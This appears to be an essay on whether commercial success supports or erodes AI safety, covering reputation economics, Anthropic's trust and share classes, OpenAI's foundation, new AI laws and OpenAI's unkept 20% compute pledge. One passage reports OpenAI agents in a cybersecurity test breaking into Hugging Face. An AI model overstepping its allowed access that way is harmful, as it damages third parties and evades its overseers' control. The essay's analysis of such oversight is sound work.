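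Insurance could reward safety earlier. An insurer that has to pay for a developer's accidents will want to inspect the developer's safeguards before agreeing to a price, and can charge a careless developer more. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses, because an insurer can estimate them from past claims and afford to pay them. Anthropic warned investors that the largest accidents might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". If insurers won't cover a catastrophe, they have little reason to inspect the safeguards against it.

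### When a reputation is worth more than a shortcut

Even without a lawsuit, a firm may keep a costly safeguard because it fears losing its customers' trust. Economists have worked out when that fear is strong enough to make a firm keep the safeguard.

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) studies products whose quality buyers can't check before paying. It shows that a firm will keep its quality high without a court forcing it to if its price is far enough above its costs, because cheating would save money once but lose profitable sales in future. Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) explains where the higher price comes from. A new firm has to sell good products at a loss until buyers learn how good they are, and the premium it charges later is the return on that investment.

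A simple version of their reasoning applies to an AI safeguard. Suppose customers' trust brings a firm an extra profit of *P* a year, after it has paid for its safeguards. The firm could quietly drop one safeguard and save *C* a year. In each year without the safeguard, customers find out with probability *q*, and the firm then permanently loses the extra profit. The firm values a dollar of profit next year at *d* dollars today, where *d* is less than 1. A firm that might not survive the year therefore has a low *d*.

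If the firm drops the safeguard for one year, it gains *C*. It puts at risk the premiums from next year onward, which are worth *dP* + *d*²*P* + *d*³*P* and so on today. That series adds up to *dP*/(1 − *d*). Since the firm loses this amount with probability *q*, it will keep the safeguard if

*C* ≤ *dqP*/(1 − *d*).

The limit is the same for a firm that plans to go without the safeguard every year until customers find out.

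The table gives the largest yearly saving that a firm would turn down if trust were worth $100 million a year to it.

| | Customers are certain to find out (*q* = 1) | Customers have a 10% chance of finding out each year (*q* = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure firm (*d* = 0.9) | $900 million | $90 million |
| Firm unsure of its survival (*d* = 0.5) | $100 million | $10 million |

A secure firm whose failures are easy to see would keep a safeguard even if dropping it saved $900 million a year, nine times what the firm earns annually from being trusted. In that case the market protects safety very well. A firm that is unsure of its survival and unlikely to be found out would drop any safeguard that cost more than $10 million, as people who worry about commercial pressure predict. The two views can therefore agree about how firms reason and still disagree about how visible failures are and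 how secure firms feel.

Success makes a firm more secure, which raises *d*. It also tends to raise *P*, but that helps only with safeguards whose cost rises more slowly than *P*. A team of fifty people who try to break a model costs about the same whether the firm earns $1 billion or $50 billion, so a larger premium makes the team easier to justify. But a two-month delay costs more as sales grow, and if *P* and *C* both double, the firm is as tempted to skip the delay as before. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". A successful firm can face that test too, because it has more sales to lose by waiting.

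A secure firm may also have a low *d* because its managers expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. They may care much more about being ahead when that happens than about the ordinary profits a good reputation would bring in the following decade.

The assumption that customers leave forever favors the view that the market rewards safety. If they came back after two years, the secure firm whose failures are always visible would turn down savings of at most $171 million, instead of $900 million. A race to the top would strengthen the incentive, since customers are more likely to leave a disgraced firm, and stay away, if its rivals offer an equally safe product.

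For catastrophic risks, the main difficulty is that *q* can be very low. Suppose that dropping a safeguard adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year, and that customers would learn of the change only from a disaster. Then *q* is 0.001, and even the secure firm would drop the safeguard to save more than $900,000 a year. Outside audits and whistleblowers could raise *q* a great deal by exposing a missing safeguard before a disaster.

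The condition also shows how much trust must be worth for a firm to keep a safeguard. If *q* is 0.1 and the safeguard costs $500 million a year, a secure firm needs a premium of about $556 million a year, while the firm unsure of its survival needs $5 billion. Those sums are large, though perhaps not impossible for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

### What business customers pay for

Business customers are the most likely to pay such a premium, since they compare suppliers carefully and answer to their own clients and regulators. Nick Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks supported their impression.

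Other accounts of what buyers want offer less evidence. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* cites recent surveys in which buyers had persistent problems with reliability and security. Such complaints show that buyers care about these qualities, but not how much more they would pay for them. The investment site inter.capital goes further, claiming that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defense and health care, where buyers screen a supplier's governance. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which makes the claim about defense doubtful, and a site that writes for investors has reason to make governance sound profitable.

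Market shares are at least consistent with a reward for safety. A survey that the investment firm Menlo Ventures released in July 2025 gave Anthropic about a third of the enterprise market, against 25% for OpenAI and about 20% for Google. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, and OpenAI disputed the figures. But Anthropic was also ahead in numbers the two companies showed investors that summer, reporting $3.1 billion from developers who connect their software to its models, against OpenAI's $2.9 billion. By the time of its listing, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, over twelve times as many as a year earlier.

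Most of this growth probably came from better products. Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business customers largely because it outperformed rivals at the tasks they cared about, above all coding. The design company Figma chose it for the quality of its code, and Microsoft chose it because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, used it to cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 15 minutes. These customers might have bought the same model from a company that was careless about safety.

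Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 also suggests that performance matters more than reputation. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users had disliked several versions of Claude, while OpenAI's Astra had impressed them. If trust were the main reason customers chose Anthropic, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. A cleaner test would be whether customers pay more for the safer of two equally capable models, but these companies' models seldom differ only in safety.

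Anthropic presents safety to investors as part of its appeal. The cover of its prospectus links its unusual legal structure to its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility", and its video for prospective shareholders has a chapter on "Frontier and safety research". But the prospectus also indicates that safety could lose the company sales. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the prospectus warns that the dispute could lead customers to put off buying, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

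Talking about safety may also put buyers off. Fortune (2026) compared Amodei's public warnings to airlines' use of the word "safe", which they dropped because it made passengers think of crashes. Banks' purchasing departments are harder to frighten than airline passengers, and Anthropic has had little trouble finding customers. Still, a company can't assume that buyers will reward it for describing the dangers of its product.

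### Protection that no single customer buys

"Safety" means several things in these sales. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. Her test, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?", is about reliability. A hospital also wants data security, so that the model doesn't reveal patients' records. In both cases, the customer that pays for the protection gets most of the benefit, as does a company that buys cybersecurity software to protect its own network.

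Protection against a catastrophe is different because everyone receives it, including people who never bought anything. If the whole loss from the $100 billion accident in the earlier example fell on 10,000 business customers, each would lose $10 million. A safeguard that lowers the accident's probability by one percentage point would then be worth $100,000 to each customer. If the safeguard costs $800 million, they could pay $80,000 each and gain $20,000 each. But a customer that refuses to pay saves $80,000 and reduces the fund by only 0.01%, so it gets almost the same protection if the others pay. Every customer has the same reason to refuse. In reality, much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers, which further weakens the market's demand for the safeguard.

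Investors also lack information about the risks to other people. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the prospectus contained little about the risks to everyone else. That isn't surprising, since a prospectus exists to tell buyers of shares what they might lose, but investors who rely on it get little help in rewarding a firm for protecting other people.

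Some safety features that customers want also protect against catastrophe. Anthropic uses "constitutional classifiers", separate AI models that check users' requests for attempts to get around Claude's rules and also check Claude's answers. A company buys that protection to stop its chatbot from leaking secrets or producing hate speech, and the same system can block instructions for making a biological weapon. This overlap is the best commercial argument for safety at the frontier, because ordinary customers pay for part of the public's protection without intending to.

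The overlap has limits, since delaying a release to finish testing for dangerous abilities does not make a customer's chatbot work better. Sometimes the two kinds of safety conflict. To catch a person who spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests, a developer has to keep records of those requests, but a customer with confidential data would rather it kept none. Mowshowitz listed data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model when explaining the company's slower growth.

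## The view that commitments last only when someone can enforce them

A firm that keeps a safeguard to protect its reputation has a reason to keep it only while that reputation is profitable. If a rival catches up, or customers stop asking about safety, the same reasoning that led the firm to keep the safeguard last year can lead it to drop it. Some people therefore think that a commitment lasts only if someone other than the firm's managers can compel the firm to keep it.

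The condition for keeping a costly safeguard, given in the previous section, can include such compulsion. In it, *P* is the yearly profit from trust, *C* the yearly saving from dropping the safeguard, *q* the yearly chance of discovery, and *d* today's value of a dollar earned next year. If discovery also brings a penalty of *F*, the firm keeps the safeguard when

*C* ≤ *q*[*F* + *dP*/(1 − *d*)].

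Once trust earns the firm nothing extra, *P* is zero and only the penalty gives it a reason to keep the safeguard. Even a large penalty does little if discovery is unlikely, because *q* multiplies the penalty too.

Some enforcers can forbid a release or dismiss the people who ordered it, so they don't need a penalty. NPR reported that on the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. On this view, whether that promise lasts depends on who could make him keep it.

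### Power on paper

The best-known attempt to discipline an AI company from the inside failed in four days. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. He came back, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The episode therefore didn't test a safety commitment, but it did show that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect if the staff threaten to leave with him.

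*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post, applied the same worry to Anthropic. A trust meant to oppose people with enormous financial incentives has a hard task, and its founding documents could leave it weak in practice even if nobody intended that. Outsiders couldn't check at the time because the trust agreement was private. Anthropic has since filed it with its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

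### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic has divided its votes among five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors |
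| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Only classes A and N carry a claim on profits. The public's shares carry votes, but the founders can outvote them on any general matter, and Anthropic could issue more stock without weakening the founders' majority. Each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the special share's vote. Since the founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, their control should depend less over time on their own money, which may make them more willing to forgo profit. It also means shareholders will have no way to remove them.

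If most of the founders can't agree how to use the founders' share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once.

Until then, the main check on the founders is the trust. It has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trustees choose new members by majority vote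 and can renew their one-year terms without limit.

The trustees must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill that committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She can't veto a trustee, but the exemption has given one of the executives the trust oversees advance notice of its appointments.

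The trustees influence Anthropic mainly by choosing and removing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide on a dangerous release. Anthropic does have a board committee on safety and risk, and both of its members in October, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, held seats that the trust fills. If executives wanted to release a model that those two distrusted, they could intervene only if somebody told them in time and enough other directors agreed.

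The trust hasn't always used its power. In early October, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. During those months, Amodei and the two other shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the trust's directors on a release, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

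### How the trust could lose

The founders and their allies can also remove the trust. NPR reports that dissolving it requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz says that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The two accounts differ on whose votes the founders would need, but neither lists the trustees' consent as a condition.

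Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described to NPR how this might happen. If the trust's directors wanted to hold back an advanced model for two months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralize its rights. The founders must be unanimous, so any one of them could prevent this by refusing.

Outside investors used to have more power over the trust. When Anthropic set it up, its lawyers gave a large majority of stockholders the right to amend the arrangement without the trustees' agreement, as a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). As late as June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that counted this right among the main differences between Anthropic's structure and OpenAI's. If NPR's account is accurate, investors can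 no longer end the trust against the founders' wishes. That would protect Anthropic's commitments from shareholders who want faster returns, but much less from the people who run the company.

Many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission, which could lead them to side with the trust. But they also hold about $232 billion of its shares, or nearly $44 million each on average, and a long delay could lower the value of those shares. Rijo found that employees lose their special voting stock if they go to work for a competitor, so a researcher who resigns in protest and joins one loses a vote on the protections that he or she may have resigned over.

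Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic and have contractual rights, but no general vote. The agreements Anthropic filed in October let Google tie $30 billion of financing to revenue targets, Rijo reports, and about $10 billion of Google's conditional financing was still available after the listing. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights aren't evidence that they have pressured Anthropic. Still, a financier who can withhold money when revenue falls short gives managers a reason not to delay a product, even if the financier never mentions safety.

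### Who can sue

Anthropic must balance stockholders' returns against its public purpose, which is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It must also weigh the interests of people its conduct affects, but they can't sue if it gets the balance wrong. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that public-benefit status doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders.

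Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, lets stockholders sue over how directors balance profit with the company's public benefit purpose only if together they own at least 2% of the shares. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Anthropic reached on listing, 2% would cost $30 billion. Going public lowered the threshold to about 24,000 shares at the offer price, which a charity or a wealthy critic could afford.

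A lawsuit would still be hard to win. Delaware courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. The law is more useful for defending directors who delay a model than for suing directors who don't.

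The trust agreement's 2023 terms also allowed enforcement by the company and by groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. Members of the public could not enforce it, so a person who feared a catastrophe from Claude but owned no shares would have to rely on the company or those stockholders to act.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI gave public officials a larger role, though not voluntarily. Because a charity controlled the company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. They set conditions before letting the plan proceed in October 2025. OpenAI's commercial arm is now a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors.

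On safety and security, the conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. Anthropic's directors must balance the two. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. No comparable body at Anthropic has such a specific power.

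In practice, the committee comes late in the process. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee can stop a release he has approved, but only by openly disagreeing with him, and the company's staff once brought him back after he was dismissed.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both jobs, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in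 September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

The attorneys general can enforce these conditions in court, and they hold no shares in OpenAI, do not work there and do not sit on its board. Anthropic's structure has no comparable enforcer. The attorneys general can also agree to change the conditions, and Fortune quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Such a request would be a useful test of enforcement, because it would come when keeping the commitment was costing OpenAI money.

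### When a framework becomes a legal duty

State attorneys general gained leverage over OpenAI because of its history as a charity, but they have no such leverage over most AI developers. Legislators have found a more general method, which is to require each firm to publish a safety framework and penalize it for breaking its own rules.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, although it remains legally unclear what counts as one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. A developer may rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

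New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but New York cannot enforce it until it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Developers that don't sign are still bound by the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

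The table sets the maximum fines against Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $128,000 a minute.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeated violation | About 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual revenue, or about $2 billion | About 11 days |

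The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a developer releases a model without a required safeguard and leaves it on sale for 30 days, a court might count one violation or thirty. Thirty violations would cost $30 million, which Anthropic earns in less than four hours.

By the earlier formula, the firm that was unsure of its survival and had a 10% chance of being found out would spend up to $10 million a year to keep a safeguard if there were no fine. SB 53's $1 million fine for one violation would raise that limit to only $10.1 million. The largest EU fine would raise it to about $210 million, provided the firm expected the Commission to impose it.

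A small fine can still have larger consequences. To bring a case, the attorney general has to establish publicly that the firm broke its word, which customers might otherwise never learn. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes a broken commitment more likely to be discovered. But if customers no longer care whether the firm keeps its word, it faces only the small fine.

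### Promises to customers and investors

Older laws against deception can apply to a safety promise even where no legislature has written rules for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead their customers. Such action can make a voluntary promise binding, as it did for Facebook. The commission accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order to stop. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, about 9% of its revenue in the previous year. The fine was large because the order bound Facebook to wording that, unlike its own privacy policy, it could not rewrite.

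In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena demands evidence but doesn't accuse a company of breaking the law, and the inquiry may end without a case.

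California has gone further and sued OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its lawsuit of 16 November, the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The case is at an early stage, but it could matter more than a fine for one broken rule because a court can order a company to change how it works.

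Investors could claim the largest sums. Buyers in a public offering can sue over a false or misleading statement in the registration statement that mattered to the shares' value, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If such a statement made Anthropic's shares fall 10% below the offer price, buyers of the $81.34 billion offering could in principle claim about $8 billion, roughly four times the largest EU fine. To sue over later remarks, including Amodei's on the day of the listing, they would also have to prove intent to deceive or recklessness.

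But a company can protect itself from investors' claims by warning them of the risks. Anthropic told investors there was "no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate, so a shareholder could hardly claim to have relied on them. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances, and "as long as is necessary" is vague. Securities law therefore gives a company good reason to describe a danger frankly but only an indirect reason to reduce it. The law is also untested against the leading independent laboratories, since Anthropic has been listed for just over two weeks and OpenAI has postponed its listing.

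### Vaguer promises, weak trustees and bad rules

If the state can fine a firm for breaking its own rules, the firm's lawyers will want fewer rules. An attorney general can prove that a developer broke a promise to pause whenever a model passes a certain test, but not a promise that it "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied already used such phrases for important steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final decision. SB 53 could make this worse, because the more specific a developer's commitments are, the more violations it could be held liable for.

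Legislators can respond by setting a minimum. The EU's code sets criteria that a framework must meet, so a signatory can't comply by promising almost nothing. Stelling and colleagues found that for many measures, at least one company had made a much stronger commitment than its peers. A regulator could require those measures of every company, and none could easily call them impossible. Companies' commitments were also vague before most of the legal threat arose, so repealing the fines would not make the commitments precise.

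The objection to trusts and foundations is that they depend on the character of the people in them. Trustees get much of their information from the company, and they may hesitate to confront founders who helped choose the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, which seems fair, since none of its four trustees is known mainly for work on AI.

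According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. A similar duty to notify the trust before each major release, with the test results attached, would give it the information it lacks. But no rule can make the trustees willing to act, which is a reason to have more than one enforcer. An attorney general with the same test results could act even if the trustees were afraid to.

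Enforcement could also preserve a bad rule. If the law makes it costly to abandon an outdated test, a developer will keep running it and spend less on a better one. SB 53 avoids this by letting firms rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. But a firm that wants to release a model its framework forbids can then change the framework first, and the state can enforce only the new version. A compulsory wait of, say, three months between weakening a rule and relying on the change would preserve most of the flexibility while making the change much less useful to a firm in a hurry.

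The hardest problem is that enforcers have their own incentives. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected, and OpenAI is a large employer in California. A government may even want a firm to remove a safeguard, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Anthropic's limits on military use. A commitment that only one official can enforce lasts as long as that official wants to enforce it. A firm that has to satisfy a trust, two states and the European Commission finds it harder to abandon its promises, because all of them would have to lose interest at once.

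## How much firms spend on safety and whether it grows with revenue

A regulator or trustee can hold a firm to a promise about safety spending only if someone can measure the spending. The same measurement is needed to judge whether commercial success helps or harms safety. Safety budgets should grow as firms earn more if success funds safety, but other spending should crowd them out if commercial pressure weakens safeguards. Firms publish few figures that could test these views, and the figures depend heavily on what each firm counts as safety spending.

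### What counts as safety spending

Much of the work that firms do to prevent harm also helps their business. Alignment training, for example, makes a model better at following customers' instructions. Security staff who stop thieves from copying a model and running it without its safeguards also protect the firm's trade secrets. Content moderation keeps out illegal images that would make a chatbot hard to sell.

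Suppose a firm spends $300 million on alignment training, $100 million on security, $100 million on content moderation, and $50 million on tests and research that no customer would notice. The firm could honestly report $550 million of safety spending, and a critic who counted only work that doesn't help sales could just as honestly report $50 million.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting computing power as used for capabilities research if the work makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Most alignment training would then not count as safety work. This strict rule suits their purpose of checking whether firms have slowed down, because a firm could otherwise relabel its capabilities research as safety research. But it would understate the safety efforts of a firm whose best safeguards also improve its product.

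Research automation may become the largest expense that is hard to classify as safety or capabilities spending. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". That may be true, but it would still be unclear how much of the development cost to count as safety. If OpenAI used the system mostly to build more capable models, counting the whole cost would greatly overstate its safety spending.

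### Staff, computing power and dollars

Even firms that agreed on a definition could report very different shares, depending on whether they measured staff, computing or total spending. For example, a firm might have 1,000 employees who cost $1 million each and a computing bill of $5 billion. If 100 of the employees work on safety and use $150 million of the computing, safety accounts for 10% of staff, 3% of computing and about 4% of total spending ($250 million out of $6 billion). The firm would probably prefer to report the share of staff because it is the largest.

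Safety's share also depends on the total it is measured against. Dean and Larsen describe a hypothetical firm that uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 4% for other research. The rest serves customers, runs classifiers that check for misuse, or sits idle. If all the "other research" were about safety, safety would take up 4% of the firm's computing but about 6% of its research computing. Counting the classifiers, which use another 4%, would bring safety to 8% of all computing.

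### Growing spending and a shrinking share

Suppose a firm's budget grows from $1 billion to $20 billion and its safety spending rises from $50 million to $400 million. Safety spending has grown eightfold, but its share of the budget has fallen from 5% to 2% because less than 2% of the additional $19 billion went to safety. People who think success pays for safety would expect the increase in spending, while people who worry about commercial pressure would expect the fall in share.

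Economists would measure this relationship with an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which safety spending rises when the whole budget rises by 1%. Here it is ln 8 / ln 20, or about 0.7. Safety spending grows with the budget if the elasticity is above 0, but its share of the budget grows only if the elasticity is above 1. Between those values, spending rises while its share falls, so people who say safety funding is growing and people who say it is falling behind can both cite the same firm.

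Whether the amount spent on safety or its share of the total matters more depends on the work. A method for examining a model's internal workings doesn't necessarily cost twenty times as much to develop at a firm with twenty times the budget, so the amount is the better guide. Monitoring has to keep up with the number of requests, so its share of computing is more informative. If that share falls, the firm has either found a method that uses less computing or started checking less.

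A falling share of safety staff is also hard to avoid in a firm that began as a research group. Nolan reports that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, many of whom do work it didn't need when it had nothing to sell. Hiring them lowers the share even if nobody leaves the safety teams.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety spending in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, starting by building an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment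 Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying this "is not a small amount".

The promise was less definite than it sounded. OpenAI dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It fixed the amount at a fifth of what it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. OpenAI also didn't explain how it would spread the computing power over the four years, and Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never told the team either. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

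*Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates OpenAI's computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table uses these estimates to calculate how much of OpenAI's computing power the promise would have required. It takes the 2023 estimate as the amount OpenAI had "secured", which may be too low if the company was also counting chips it had ordered.

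| Year | OpenAI's estimated computing power (H100 equivalents) | Share needed if the promise meant 20% every year | Share needed if it meant 5% every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Even if OpenAI had promised 20% every year, its 2025 computing power could have supplied all four years' worth in less than 18 days.

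About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

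Kahn's sources were anonymous, but their account matches Leike's public statement when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to reinstate him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the person best able to argue for its budget. Another source said the team had been short of computing from the start. The shortage may therefore be partly due to office politics rather than entirely to commercial pressure.

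Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people left on their team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike's criticism by saying that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical work on controlling future ones.

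Altman restated the promise on X on 1 August 2024, writing that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This version is easier to meet in that "safety efforts" could include filters for ChatGPT as well as research on superintelligence. But it no longer mentions computing secured by July 2023, and if it meant a fifth of all OpenAI's computing in 2024, it would have required about 77,000 H100 equivalents instead of about 21,000. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether it kept either version.

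If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI did not keep its promise as most readers would have understood it. A breach is harder to prove, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and the company never published a schedule. The episode fits poorly with the view that firms fund more safety work as they grow, because OpenAI's computing power nearly quadrupled in the year it closed the team, which made the original promise much easier to keep.

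Leaving most of the computing until the fourth year would also have made it less useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among customers, capabilities research and safety research during a period of very rapid AI progress. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later danger, so in the main version of the model, the laboratory should shift computing from customers to safety early. Doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Gan also found that a laboratory loses little by fixing safety's share before it knows how well the research will work, unless that research also advances capabilities. This supports making a promise like OpenAI's, provided the firm delivers the computing early.

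### Teams that firms opened and closed

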